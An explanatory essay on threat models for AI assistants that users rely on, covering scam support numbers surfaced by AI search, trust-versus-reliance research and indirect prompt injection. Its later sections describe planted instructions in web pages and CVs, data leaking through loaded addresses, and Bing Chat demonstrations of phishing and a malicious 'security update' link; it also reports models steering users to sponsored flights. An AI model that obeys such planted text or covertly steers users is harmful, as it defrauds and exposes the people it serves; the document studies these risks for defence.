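# Security threat models when users trust AI assistants

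## What do trust, reliance and a threat model mean here?

An AI assistant is a system built on a language model that answers a user's questions and may also read files, remember facts and use tools for the user. ChatGPT and Claude are well-known examples, and Google's AI Overviews, the written summaries above its search results, do part of the same job. An agent is an assistant that uses tools to carry out tasks in several steps with limited supervision. It might find an invoice in a mailbox, compare it with a contract and pay it. People now ask these systems many questions that they once answered by reading search results. Anyone who can influence an assistant's answers can therefore reach its users through a channel those users already trust. Research on this danger draws on computer security and on the psychology of how people use machines, and the two fields use some of the same words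 differently.

Suppose a customer's bank card stops working. She asks an assistant for the bank's support number and dials the one number in the reply. She assumes that the assistant read genuine sources, probably the bank's website, and reported the number accurately. She also assumes that it worked only for her, and that nobody else influenced which number it gave. The reply itself gives her no way to check these assumptions.

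Such requests do go wrong. The OECD's *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, records that AI Overviews repeatedly displayed fraudulent support numbers and that callers reported financial losses and unauthorised charges. Android Authority reports that Alex Rivlin, a business owner, was looking for the cruise company Royal Caribbean's phone number and got a scammer's instead. Tom's Guide's *I almost got scammed by AI Overviews* reports that banks and credit unions have begun to warn customers against using phone numbers from AI search results.

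### Error, outside manipulation and operator bias

If an assistant's reply leads a user to call a scammer, the user cannot tell from the reply why the number was wrong. The assistant may simply have made a mistake, usually called a hallucination. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language-model applications, defines a hallucination as fluent output that is not supported by the model's input, the documents it retrieved, or the world, and adds that confident delivery is not a reliable sign of support. Willison (2024) describes a man who found a suspicious number for Facebook support through a Google search and asked Meta's own chatbot whether it was genuine. The chatbot confirmed it, but the number belonged to a scammer, who profited from the answer without having done anything to cause it. The *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*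 (2025) puts false output that arises "without external manipulation" in a separate class.

An outsider can produce an identical reply by manipulating the assistant or what it reads. It is not clear how the false numbers got into AI Overviews, but the best guess is that scammers published them beside the names of large companies on many obscure pages, and the system picked them up. An attacker can also hide instructions in a page or email that the assistant reads (indirect prompt injection), plant false information in its memory, or tamper with the model. An assistant is compromised when its output or actions serve someone other than its user because an attacker has influenced its inputs, memory, tools or model. By this definition, a page written to fool human searchers compromises an assistant that repeats it, even if the attacker did not have assistants in mind.

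A compromised assistant can give harmful output that contains no false statement. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) distinguish factual errors from what they call bad advice, which is coherent but harmful. "A password is a type of dog" is a factual error, while "A password should be 3 characters long" is bad advice, and nothing in it contradicts what a user who knows little about passwords already believes.

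The remaining possibility is that the operator built in a bias. The operator is the company that runs the assistant and writes its standing instructions, called the system prompt. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier test of this by Wu and colleagues. The system prompt told each model that it was a booking assistant for a travel site with three sponsoring airlines. A user then asked for help getting to Mumbai, and the model could offer two flights on comparable schedules, a sponsored one at $1,200 to $1,500 and another at $500 to $700. Ten open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials on average, and two older OpenAI models did so in 53.0%. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rates fell to 1.0% and zero, but a user would probably only ask for one if they suspected something or were careful by habit.

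These results show that models will follow such instructions, but not that any large company gives them. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) states that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and appear separately under a label. Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of ads, according to the survey of official policies in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). Users have to take such statements on trust because they see neither the system prompt nor the contracts behind it.

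The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A more accurate model makes fewer accidental errors, but it may still repeat a page that someone wrote to deceive it. The operator can filter out an attacker's instructions but has no motive to filter out its own. Accidental errors also occur regardless of who benefits, whereas an attacker picks questions where a false answer is useful to them, so an assistant that is usually accurate can still be dangerous on the question about the bank. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) similarly separates failures of the agent, mistakes by the person who deployed it, and attacks from outside. In an outside attack, the deployer's account remains responsible for the session even though the attacker caused the harm.

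Outside manipulation is the main subject here, but studies of the other two are still relevant because the user sees the same interface in all three cases. For example, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports that few book buyers noticed a chatbot steering them towards sponsored titles. This is also evidence about how noticeable an attacker's steering would be.

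### The threat model

Security engineers describe such dangers in a threat model, which sets out what needs protecting, who might attack it and how, and which parts of the system are assumed to be sound. The glossary entry *threat modeling*, from the US standards institute NIST, defines the practice more abstractly as a risk assessment that models both the attack and the defence of a system, an application or a piece of data.

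The customer with the dead card needs to protect her money and the credentials that a false support agent would ask for. The likely attacker is a fraudster who has no access to the bank or to the assistant's operator and can only publish web pages. The attack would reach her through whatever the assistant reads. She assumes that the bank's website, the telephone network and the operator are sound. If she also assumes that the assistant is sound, her threat model omits the route the attacker would use.

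The word "trust" can cause confusion here because security engineers use it differently. In their sense, a trusted component is one whose failure would break the security policy, regardless of how anyone feels about it. The customer makes the assistant a trusted component when she dials the number without checking it against a second source, even if she has never thought about whether she trusts it. From here on, "trust" has only its psychological meaning, and the engineering sense is written as an assumption that some part of the system is sound.

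### Trust as an attitude, reliance as behaviour

Trust is a user's belief or attitude that the assistant will serve the user's purpose, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is what the user does with the output, mainly accepting or acting on it. The distinction goes back to research on industrial and aviation automation. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In their account, beliefs shape attitudes such as trust, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions shape behaviour. Time pressure, workload, effort and confidence in one's own skill also affect the later steps, so trust influences reliance but does not determine it.

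Another widely used definition instead makes trust a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), on how people choose between AI advisers, adopts it. Lee and See object that willingness is an intention, and that including it in trust hides the other causes of what people do. Their version is more useful for questions of security because attitude and behaviour can easily differ. The customer may doubt the assistant but call the number anyway because she is standing at a shop counter, and the fraudster gains as much as if she had believed it. Another customer may rate the assistant as fully trustworthy on a questionnaire and still use the number printed on the card.

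Lee and See also distinguish three bases of trust in automation: performance (what it does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A user of an assistant sees mostly performance. From a run of good answers, she infers that its methods are sound and that it was built to serve her interests. Lee and See describe such inferences as a normal part of how trust forms, but outside manipulation makes them unreliable. Even if the designers meant well and last week's answers were correct, today's answer can come from a page planted by an attacker.

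Over-reliance means accepting wrong or harmful output, and under-reliance means rejecting correct output. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) applies both terms to chatbots used for information search. It also cites an estimate that 88% of utterances in such tasks contain a claim worth checking, which is too many for a user to check them all. Trust calibration is the degree to which a user's reliance rises and falls with the actual reliability of the output.

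Lee and See use "calibration" more narrowly, to mean the match between a person's level of trust and the automation's capability. They use "resolution" for how finely trust tracks differences in capability, and "specificity" for whether it follows particular functions and moments. In their sense, someone who trusts an assistant "about 80%" when it is right 80% of the time is well calibrated, even with no idea which answers are wrong. The definition used here also includes the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, because a user under attack needs it most.

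These ideas predate language models. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley described the misuse of automation, meaning over-reliance that leads to monitoring failures or biased decisions, and its disuse, which they attributed largely to false alarms. Automation bias, a term from the same tradition, is the tendency to let an automated system's output replace one's own checking and judgement. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. This research explains why people stop watching a machine that usually works. It is less useful for understanding machines that an adversary controls, which was not the situation on the *Royal Majesty*.

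### Measuring calibration: 100 answers

Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong. A user accepts 76 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones. She rejects 4 of the 80 right answers, so her under-reliance is 5%. She accepts 16 of the 20 wrong answers, so her over-reliance is 80%. Overall she accepts 92% of answers, which looks only a little high for an assistant that is right 80% of the time. But her judgement gives her little protection, because she is only 15 points less likely to accept a wrong answer (80%) than a right one (95%).

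The overall rate conceals this because very different users can share it:

| User | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Overall acceptance | Difference in acceptance, right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user above | 76 | 16 | 92% | 15 points |
| A more discerning user | 80 | 12 | 92% | 40 points |
| A user whom wrong answers attract | 72 | 20 | 92% | −10 points |

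In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that how often people agree with an AI system, or switch to its answer, does not show whether they were right to do so. Many of those studies record the person's own answer first, to check whether people can tell correct AI answers from incorrect ones or just happen to agree with the AI. This method suits a doctor reading a scan better than someone asking for a phone number, who has no initial answer to record.

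The difference in acceptance also has a direct link to the definition of calibration. Let $p$ be the share of answers that are right, and let $a_R$ and $a_W$ be the rates at which the user accepts right and wrong ones. Her overall acceptance is

$$A = p\,a_R + (1-p)\,a_W,$$

and if $p$ changes while her habits stay the same, $A$ changes by $a_R - a_W$ times as much. That factor is the 15 points, or 0.15. If an attacker corrupts ten of the right answers, so that only 70 are right, her acceptance falls from 92% to 90.5%. The assistant has become ten points less reliable and her behaviour has moved by one and a half.

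Signal detection theory, a standard method for studying how people pick out a signal from noise, takes the analysis a step further by separating the ability to tell right from wrong from the general readiness to accept. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to people who check AI output. If $H$ is the share of wrong answers that a user rejects and $FA$ the share of right answers that she rejects, then

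$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(FA)\right],$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. With $H = 0.20$ and $FA = 0.05$, her sensitivity $d'$ is about 0.8, where zero would mean guessing. Her criterion $c$ is about 1.2, far to the accepting side of the neutral point at zero. With the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion she would reject about 66% of wrong answers and 34% of right ones, a difference of 31 points. So the simple difference is not wholly independent of leniency, though it is much more informative than the overall rate and needs no assumption about bell curves.

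*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets. When people's own judgement conflicted with the AI's, they switched to its advice in 34% of cases where the AI was right and 20% where it was wrong. They were far more reluctant to accept advice than the user in the example, but hardly better at telling good advice from bad.

How readily a user should accept an assistant's answers depends on the stakes. If one answer in five is wrong and the user can't tell which, going to another source is better whenever accepting a wrong answer would do more than four times as much harm as needlessly setting aside a right one. A wrong film recommendation rarely does that much harm. A wrong phone number for a bank can lead to an emptied account, while finding the number on the bank's website takes a minute. The advice in Tom's Guide to ignore contact details in AI Overviews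 entirely is therefore sound, even though most of the numbers may be correct.

The example treats all wrong answers alike, which can understate the risk from an attacker. The user caught four of the twenty wrong answers, presumably because something about them looked odd. An attacker can test a false answer on the same assistant and rewrite it until nothing looks odd. Her acceptance rate for planted answers could then approach her 95% rate for correct ones, however many ordinary mistakes she catches.

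## Do people trust AI assistants more than search engines?

The harm a planted answer does depends partly on how readily people accept an assistant's answers. Many assume that people accept these more readily than ordinary search results. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, argue that people learned from using the web to choose among sources, and that they are now learning from AI search to trust a single synthesized answer by default.

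The evidence is mixed, though most people say they trust search engines more than AI assistants. When one group is told that AI wrote a text and another is told that it did not, they rate the text about the same. But people open fewer web pages when they see an AI answer, and in one experiment they made far more wrong choices when the AI erred.

### What people say

In a 2026 YouGov survey, 28% of Americans who search online said they trust information from an AI assistant, compared with 70% for a search engine and 76% for a maps or navigation app, according to Search Engine Journal's *Only 28% Of Americans Trust AI Search*. Assistants ranked just above social media. Even when they have a specific question, 69% start at a search engine and 16% with AI. YouGov's *The New Search Journey* draws on the same survey, which also covered 18 other markets. YouGov's *How is AI changing the way people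 search for information?* (2026), which introduces the American results, gives the sample as 2,000 adults and describes trust as the biggest barrier to wider adoption.

Search Engine Journal's article ranks the United States last of 19 markets for trust in AI search, but its market-by-market figures measure use. It reports that 48% of Americans search with AI, compared with 54% of people in Great Britain and 89% in India, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates. People can use a tool heavily and still doubt it, so these figures don't show how trust varies between markets.

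Surveys about news show that variation more clearly. The Reuters Institute (2026) surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for its yearly *Digital News Report*. Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* reports that about a fifth of them trust answers from AI chatbots, but only 6% do in the UK. More people trust search engines, though the gap is much smaller than in YouGov's American figures. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, 32% trust news they find through search engines, 22% trust news on social media and 20% trust news in AI answers.

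These averages combine people who use chatbots with people who never have. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that 44% of active users trust AI-delivered news, and that 10% of respondents get news from chatbots each week. If the active users are that 10%, about 17% of everyone else trusts AI answers. A low national average can therefore include a minority who trust AI much more, and an attacker who works through an assistant reaches only the people who use it. None of these figures shows whether those users trust the assistant more than they trust a search engine.

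Reported trust is higher when surveys ask about AI summaries in search results. Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* reports on an August 2025 survey of 5,153 US adults. Of those who had seen such summaries, 53% had at least some trust in the information and 46% had little or none. Only 6% trusted it a lot, so the result depends heavily on what counts as trust. In six countries, half of the people who come across AI search answers trust them, while 29% of all respondents trust ChatGPT, according to the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025).

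The comparison is also difficult because search engines now include AI answers. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, found that AI Overviews appeared in about 42% of their American participants' Google searches. Some of the 70% who told YouGov that they trust search engines presumably had these pages in mind. In Pew's survey, 13% of adults were not sure how often they see AI summaries. People who say they trust Google but not AI can therefore still act on answers written by Google's AI.

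### The same text under two labels

A survey cannot separate people's opinion of AI from their experience of its answers, which may be better or worse than what they find by searching. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) held the answers constant. In March and April 2024 they recruited 4,927 people, matched to the US population on age, gender and ethnicity, and randomly assigned them to six groups of about 800. Everyone read answers from Google's AI search to the same nine queries. Five queries concerned policy disputes, such as whether gun control reduces crime, and the others covered inflation, jobs replaced by AI, adult vaccines and climate change.

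One group saw the plain text and learned that generative AI had created it. A second group saw the same text in Google's featured snippet box, which has long shown a short extract above some search results, and the researchers told them that AI had not created it. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that each response was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. Li and Aral reversed the bias score and averaged the five ratings. They also asked whether participants would share the response with a friend.

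Trust was 0.043 points lower under the AI label, a tiny gap that may not exist. The gap is statistically significant in the main analysis, but that analysis treats each person's nine ratings as separate observations, which makes the estimate look more precise than it is. In a stricter check, Li and Aral randomly reshuffled people among the groups 500 times, and about 27% of the reshuffles produced a gap at least as large. The evidence is stronger for the difference in willingness to share, 0.141 points, because only 2.4% of reshuffles produced a difference at least that large. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that people prefer text because AI wrote it, and only weak evidence that they rate it lower.

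Participants who believed they were reading AI text spent about 2.5 seconds longer on each page than those who believed they were not, so the label did not make people careless either. People with a college degree, people who work in technology and frequent users of AI rated the AI-labelled text higher than others did. The news survey found a similar gap between users and non-users.

Three more groups saw the AI text with an added feature. A fourth first read Google's explanation of how its AI search works, which made no difference on average. Adding reference links raised trust by 0.091 points, about twice the size of the label effect. For seven of the nine queries, Li and Aral also prepared a version with one link that was broken or led to an irrelevant page. Participants' ratings of those answers differed by only 0.021 points from their ratings of answers whose links were all working and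 relevant, a gap that could easily be chance. Even on the first query, where people with links took the most time and clicked the most, there was no sign that they noticed a bad link.

The experiment shows that links add a little credibility to an answer whether or not they support the text. An attacker who can shape an answer can therefore gain that credibility without having sources that support it. The experiment does not show that links make people believe false statements, because only one link per answer was faulty and the text above it stayed the same.

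Colour highlighting, by contrast, lowered trust by 0.157 points across two versions taken together. One version marked well-supported statements in green and marked statements in orange if Google had found conflicting content or none. The other had only the orange marks. According to the paper's abstract, displaying the AI's confidence reduces trust whether that confidence is high or low. The design cannot support this, because nobody saw green highlighting alone. The paper's averages also suggest a different explanation, since trust was 0.338 points lower for answers with only orange marks than for answers with both colours. If participants saw the two versions about equally often, the orange-only answers account for almost the whole drop, which would suggest that people reacted sensibly to warnings and ignored reassurance.

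A third group saw a line stating what share of users had found the information helpful. Scores were 0.213 points lower when that share was low than when it was high. The researchers picked the percentages at random, so, like the links, they carried no information about the answer.

All of these ratings concern public questions on which most participants already had opinions, and nobody had to call a number or spend money based on an answer. The "traditional search" group and the AI group both read a single block of text. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of the label, but it omits the list of results, the feature that most distinguishes a search engine from an assistant.

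### What a results page lets people check

An ordinary search results page lists links, each with a site name, an address and a snippet of text. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this format helps readers judge the results. Readers can see who published each result, open the original, and compare several results to see whether sources agree. The ranking also gives some indication of authority, because search engines try to place authoritative pages first. Aral and colleagues add that people developed habits around such pages, such as opening several tabs and looking for an author's credentials or a date.

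For a customer whose bank card has stopped working, the most useful cue on a results page would be disagreement between sources. Suppose the bank's own site lists one support number and an obscure directory lists another. A results page may show both numbers next to two very different web addresses, and the conflict is a warning even to someone who had no suspicions. An assistant that read the same two pages has to choose a number before it replies, and if it chooses the wrong one, nothing in the reply contradicts it.

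| What the reader can check | Results page | Single answer without links | Single answer with links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who published the claim | Name and address beside each result | Nothing to go on | Names of the cited pages, usually less prominent |
| Whether sources disagree | Often visible in the snippets | Only if the answer mentions it | Only if the answer mentions it or the reader opens several links |
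| Author, date and context | One click away | Requires a new search | One click away |
| What else the system found | Further down the page | Nothing to go on | Only the pages it cites |

Links restore some of what users lose when a single answer replaces a list of search results, but not reliably. When Aral and colleagues ran thousands of real queries through Google in 2025, its AI answers displayed references 92% of the time, but only half the time for queries about Covid. A link also helps only if the linked page supports the claim. Aral and colleagues cite a 2025 audit of models with web access, which found that the cited sources did not fully support between 50% and 90% of responses.

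Across 2.8 million results from 2024 and 2025, Aral and colleagues found less variety in AI answers than in traditional search results for every category of query. AI answers also linked to fewer sources that a media-rating database rates as highly credible, and to more that it rates as having low credibility. Less variety is not always bad, since someone looking for a bank's support number needs only the correct one. But an answer drawn from one planted page can look identical to one drawn from ten pages that agree.

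A results page can still be unsafe. The man in Willison's story found the fraudulent Facebook number through an ordinary Google search. The page lets people check what they find, but they may not do so.

### What people do when the answer is wrong

Spatharioti and colleagues compared the two kinds of search in an experiment with 90 Americans in the spring of 2023. Participants imagined running a delivery service and chose between two cars in each of five tasks. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length, so every task had a correct answer. The researchers randomly gave each participant either a search engine built on Microsoft's Bing or a tool built on GPT-3.5, then a leading OpenAI model, which answered questions in prose without links. The first four tasks involved popular cars that the model usually got right. The fifth included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, for which the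 model tended to report the cargo space with the rear seats up when the task called for seats down.

| | AI tool | Search engine |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 1.6 minutes | 3.4 minutes |
| Queries per task | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Correct choices, first four tasks | 95% | 92% |
| Correct choices, fifth task | 47% | 93% |

On the first four tasks, people who used the AI tool took half as long as people who searched and were no less accurate. On the fifth, they answered correctly only about half as often.

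On the last task, all 51 people with the AI tool made choices that followed its answers. The 27 who received a wrong answer chose the wrong car, and the 24 who received correct information chose correctly. By the definition used here, over-reliance among those who met the error was 100%. People who asked for one measurement at a time tended to get correct figures, while most of those who went wrong had pasted in the whole question. Nobody who received a wrong answer rephrased the question or asked again about one of the cars.

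Both groups nevertheless gave the reliability of their results similarly high ratings. The AI group enjoyed the experience much more, rating it 4.4 out of 5, compared with 3.1 for the other group. From ratings alone, the researchers would have concluded that the two tools were equally trustworthy and equally trusted.

The experiment was small and used a model that is now very old. Current assistants would probably answer the 4Runner question correctly and attach links. The experiment is still relevant to security because the researchers chose the last task to produce an error, much as an attacker would choose which question to plant a false answer on. The AI group also had little to check the answer against, because the tool displayed no sources, while the search engine often led people to pages that compared the two cars. The gap on the last task therefore reflects this lack of cues as well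 as any readiness to believe a machine.

A second experiment, with 120 people and an older model, GPT-3, suggests that the cues matter. One group saw plain answers. A second saw measurements in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less, and a third also saw the more probable measurements in green. On a task designed to produce an error, 26% of the first group chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw only red and 58% of those who saw both colours. Many people in the coloured groups asked a second question, and the researchers had arranged for later answers to be accurate, so rechecking helped more reliably than it might in real use. The three groups' ratings of reliability did not differ significantly, although similar colours changed what people said in Li and Aral's study.

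### What people do in their own browsers

Laboratory tasks may exaggerate how passively people read, because little depends on the outcome. Records of ordinary browsing avoid that problem. The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link* reports that Pew Research Center tracked nearly 69,000 Google searches by 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked an ordinary result in 8% of searches with an AI summary and 15% of those without. They clicked a source link inside the summary about 1% of the time. However, Google chooses which queries get a summary, and many of those may be simple questions that would have drawn few clicks anyway.

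Agarwal and Sen removed that uncertainty with a randomised experiment. In January and February 2026, 1,065 Americans installed a browser extension that recorded their searches for two weeks. For 374 of them, the extension also deleted AI Overviews from Google's results and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google as usual. Over 95% of each group either noticed no change or were not sure. The extension recorded when Google would have shown an AI Overview, so the researchers could compare the same kinds of query in both groups.

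For queries that triggered a summary, people made 0.61 clicks to outside websites per search when the summary was hidden and 0.38 when it was visible, a reduction of 38%. The share of searches that ended without such a click rose from 54% to 72%. The two groups behaved alike for queries that triggered no summary, as expected if the summaries caused the difference. Nearly all of the effect came from summaries at the top of the page. Summaries lower down made no difference, but Google may place them lower for different kinds of questions, which could also explain the result.

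The remaining 295 participants had their searches redirected to AI Mode, Google's conversational search. Across all queries, they made 0.36 clicks per search, compared with 0.52 for people who used Google as usual. But many of them dropped out or installed software to get around the change, so those who stayed are not a fair sample. This resistance also shows that people do not always welcome an AI answer in place of a list of results.

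Before the experiment, Agarwal and Sen asked participants to rate their trust in AI-generated information out of 5. The summaries reduced clicks by about 0.19 per search among people who gave a rating below 4 and by about 0.27 among those who gave 4 or 5, but the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. Even people with little stated trust in AI therefore opened fewer sources when a summary appeared. Comfort with AI tools made a clearer difference than trust did.

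People may click less when they see a summary because it has already answered their question, so fewer clicks do not necessarily reflect credulity. A person who wants to know when a film came out may read the date and leave satisfied. Even with summaries hidden, more than half of the affected searches ended without a click to an outside site. UCLA Anderson Review cites an analysis in which up to 68% of all US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click through to a website. Clicks are also an imperfect measure of checking, since many people open the first result simply to read more. Agarwal and Sen found no difference between the groups in satisfaction, perceived quality of information or number of searches, but they did not test whether people came away with correct answers. Their experiment shows that people visit sources less when they see summaries, which limits how much they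 can check, but it cannot show how often those visits would have exposed an error.

People appear more careful when researchers ask them directly about checking. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) surveyed 153 people, mostly students and mostly daily chatbot users. About 67% agreed that they double-check chatbot information before acting on it, and 37% agreed that they generally trust it. The two answers were almost uncorrelated (0.01), though the sample was too small to rule out a weak link and the survey measured each attitude with a single question. If the result holds, people who express distrust don't report checking noticeably more than others do.

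Such self-reports fit poorly with the browsing records. Only 17% of Americans who search with AI told YouGov they typically stop once they have its answer, and 22% said they most often click the links, according to Search Engine Journal. In Pew's logs, people clicked a summary's links in about 1% of searches. The figures are not directly comparable, because YouGov counted people by their usual habit while Pew counted searches, and chatbots may prompt more clicking than search summaries do. But the gap is large enough to suggest that people remember the times they checked better than the many times they did not.

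The low share of people who regularly click through from AI chatbots to news sources mostly reflects how few people use chatbots for news. iMEdD Lab, a journalism organisation, reports from the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey that 4% of respondents regularly click through from chatbots and 19% from search engines. Both are shares of everyone surveyed, and only about a tenth use chatbots for news in a given week. Among those users the figure is 42%, according to GIJN, which works out to about 4% of all respondents.

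### How low trust and high reliance fit together

The figures on trust and reliance conflict partly because they describe different people. Surveys of the whole public include many people who avoid assistants because they distrust them, while experiments on behaviour show every participant an AI answer. Google also shows AI answers to people who didn't seek them out, so someone who would never open a chatbot may still read an AI summary several times a day. Agarwal and Sen's results indicate that the summary's position at the top of the page matters a good deal, and readers don't need any particular trust in AI to start there.

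The rest comes from the cost of checking. Spatharioti's participants needed 1.8 minutes longer per decision with the search engine than with the AI tool. Take a person who distrusts the tool enough to expect three wrong answers in ten. Let $c$ be the time a check costs, $q$ the chance that the answer is wrong, and $L$ the time she would lose by acting on a wrong one. If a check always catches the error, skipping it saves time on average whenever

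$$qL < c, \quad\text{or}\quad L < \frac{c}{q} = \frac{1.8}{0.3} = 6 \text{ minutes}.$$

Most everyday questions fall under that limit. She could truthfully tell a pollster that she does not trust AI assistants and still accept nearly every answer they give her, which is consistent with Lee and See's account of trust and reliance.

Asking for a bank's phone number is a high-stakes question, and some people report being more careful with those. In the six countries that the Reuters Institute studied in 2025, trust in AI search answers was more conditional when the topic was health or politics, and many people said they verified such answers. But a habit of trust formed on hundreds of harmless questions may carry over to an important one. None of these experiments tested that. Their participants compared cars, rated paragraphs about public policy or searched for whatever they happened to need.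 Even a user who checks an answer may end up with another AI answer, because search engines also show AI summaries. Yazan and colleagues encountered this problem when they let participants check a chatbot against any source they liked.

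## What changes in a threat model when an assistant stands between the user and the source?

Fraudsters were manipulating search results long before AI assistants existed. Suppose a fraudster wants the customer whose bank card has stopped working to call a false support number. The fraudster must publish a page and push it up the rankings by imitating the features that search engines reward, a dishonest form of search engine optimisation. The customer must then pick out the page among the competing results and click on it, or at least read its snippet. She must also trust the number, despite any conflicting cues on the results page. The search company can stop the attack when it ranks the page, and the customer can stop it later, even by accident, by clicking on a different result.

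When a customer uses an assistant, the assistant opens the page for her, and she reads only a sentence in its reply. She judges that sentence mainly by what she thinks of the assistant. This is trust transfer, which means treating content as reliable because it appears in the assistant's reply, although it came from an unknown source. She is more likely to trust a number from a directory she would never have clicked on because the assistant has given her good answers before. Ranking still matters, because the assistant has to find the page. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced indirect prompt injection, pointed out that attackers could use SEO to put their pages in front of an assistant.

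### What the user hands over

How much the threat model changes depends on what the assistant can access. An assistant that only answers questions exposes the user to less risk than an agent that can also use their email and accounts.

| | Search results | Assistant that only answers | Agent with mail and tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the source | The user, from a ranked list | The assistant | The assistant |
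| What provenance the user sees | Site name and address of each result | Links, if the reply includes them | Often only a report that the task is finished |
| Private data within reach | What the user types into the page | The conversation and any stored memory | Also mail, files and accounts |
| How long the influence lasts | Until the user leaves the page, unless she has acted on it | The rest of the conversation, or longer with memory | Also as long as altered files or settings remain |
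| Who can act | The user | The user | The user or the agent |

Links in an assistant's reply help the user trace some of its claims, but an attacker who gets instructions into the assistant can influence the links too. Greshake and colleagues hid an instruction telling Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, not to use *The New York Times*. When they asked about the newspaper, the chatbot replied that the newspaper had lost its credibility. In one session it cited as evidence a real news article, which reported only that Twitter had removed the newspaper's verification badge. A fraudster who gets a page into ordinary search results cannot rewrite the snippets of the honest pages beside it, but an attacker who controls an assistant's summary can make an honest source appear to support a false claim, and the user has to open the source to find out.

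Private data is also easier for an attacker to reach. A fraudulent web page usually collects only what the customer types into it, but her conversation with an assistant may already contain her name, employer and medical questions, and an agent may have access to her whole mailbox. Greshake and colleagues describe how an assistant can leak such data by loading a web address that contains it, because whoever runs the site sees the address.

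The influence can also spread from one question to another. In most of their tests, the model kept following the planted instructions for the rest of the conversation. Suppose the customer asks for a summary of a recipe page and, five minutes later, for her bank's phone number. Hidden instructions in the recipe page could affect the answer about the bank, and she would have no reason to connect the two. Advice to be careful with important questions doesn't cover this, because the attack began with an unimportant one.

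### Instructions and data in one stream of text

Indirect prompt injection works because a language model receives the operator's standing instructions, the user's request and the text of a web page as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The model predicts the next token from everything before it, and nothing in that process separates text it should obey from text it should only report on.

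When a recruiter asks an assistant to score a candidate's CV, the request is an instruction and the CV is data. If the candidate has added a line in white text telling the model to approve the application, the recruiter sees nothing unusual, but the model receives the line with the rest of the CV and may follow it. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, uses this example to explain why prompt injection is so hard to fix.

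The article compares it with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. An attacker types a fragment of a database command into a web form, perhaps in the box for a surname. A badly written website pastes the fragment into its own command, and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the surname separately, so that the database never runs the surname as a command. Language models have no equivalent safeguard. Developers can make attacks harder by marking which text is data and training the model to give priority to real instructions. But the marks are part of the same sequence as everything else, and training doesn't guarantee that the model will follow them.

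David C therefore prefers to think of the model as a "confused deputy", the computer security term for a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. For example, whoever wrote a web page cannot read the customer's email directly, but can exploit her assistant's access by including text that causes it to search her mailbox and send out what it finds. A conventional program can avoid this by tracking who made each request, but a language model's output does not record which sentence led to it. A request to open the mailbox therefore looks the same whether it came from the customer or from the page.

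David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks there is a good chance that developers will never fully fix the problem. That judgement is based on how models work and could prove too pessimistic. For now, though, the worst case in the threat model for any tool an assistant can use is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to it. A designer can limit the damage by restricting the tools, even if the model still follows the wrong instructions.

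A complete fix for prompt injection would still not protect the customer from a false support number, because the fraudster's page can work without giving the assistant any instructions. It only has to present the number convincingly enough for the assistant to repeat it. Even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data would still have to judge which data is reliable.

### Which harms depend on trust

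Greshake and colleagues tried their attacks on Bing Chat, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and could read the page a user had open in Microsoft Edge. They hid instructions in web pages stored on their own computers so that the public would not encounter them. They also built mock applications that gave OpenAI models access to invented emails, an address book and a memory. Their instructions often worked on the first attempt. Bing Chat blocked some instructions when a user typed them but let them through when they were in a web page.

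Several of the harms the researchers predicted, including fraud, require a person to trust the assistant. In a demonstration, Bing Chat told the user they had won an Amazon gift card and needed to verify their account to claim it. It added that the offer would expire soon, though nobody had instructed it on how to persuade people. The researchers also had it promote a malicious link, which it presented as an urgent browser security update. They thought such a link would be more dangerous if it appeared as further reading in an ordinary answer, because genuine answers contain links like that.

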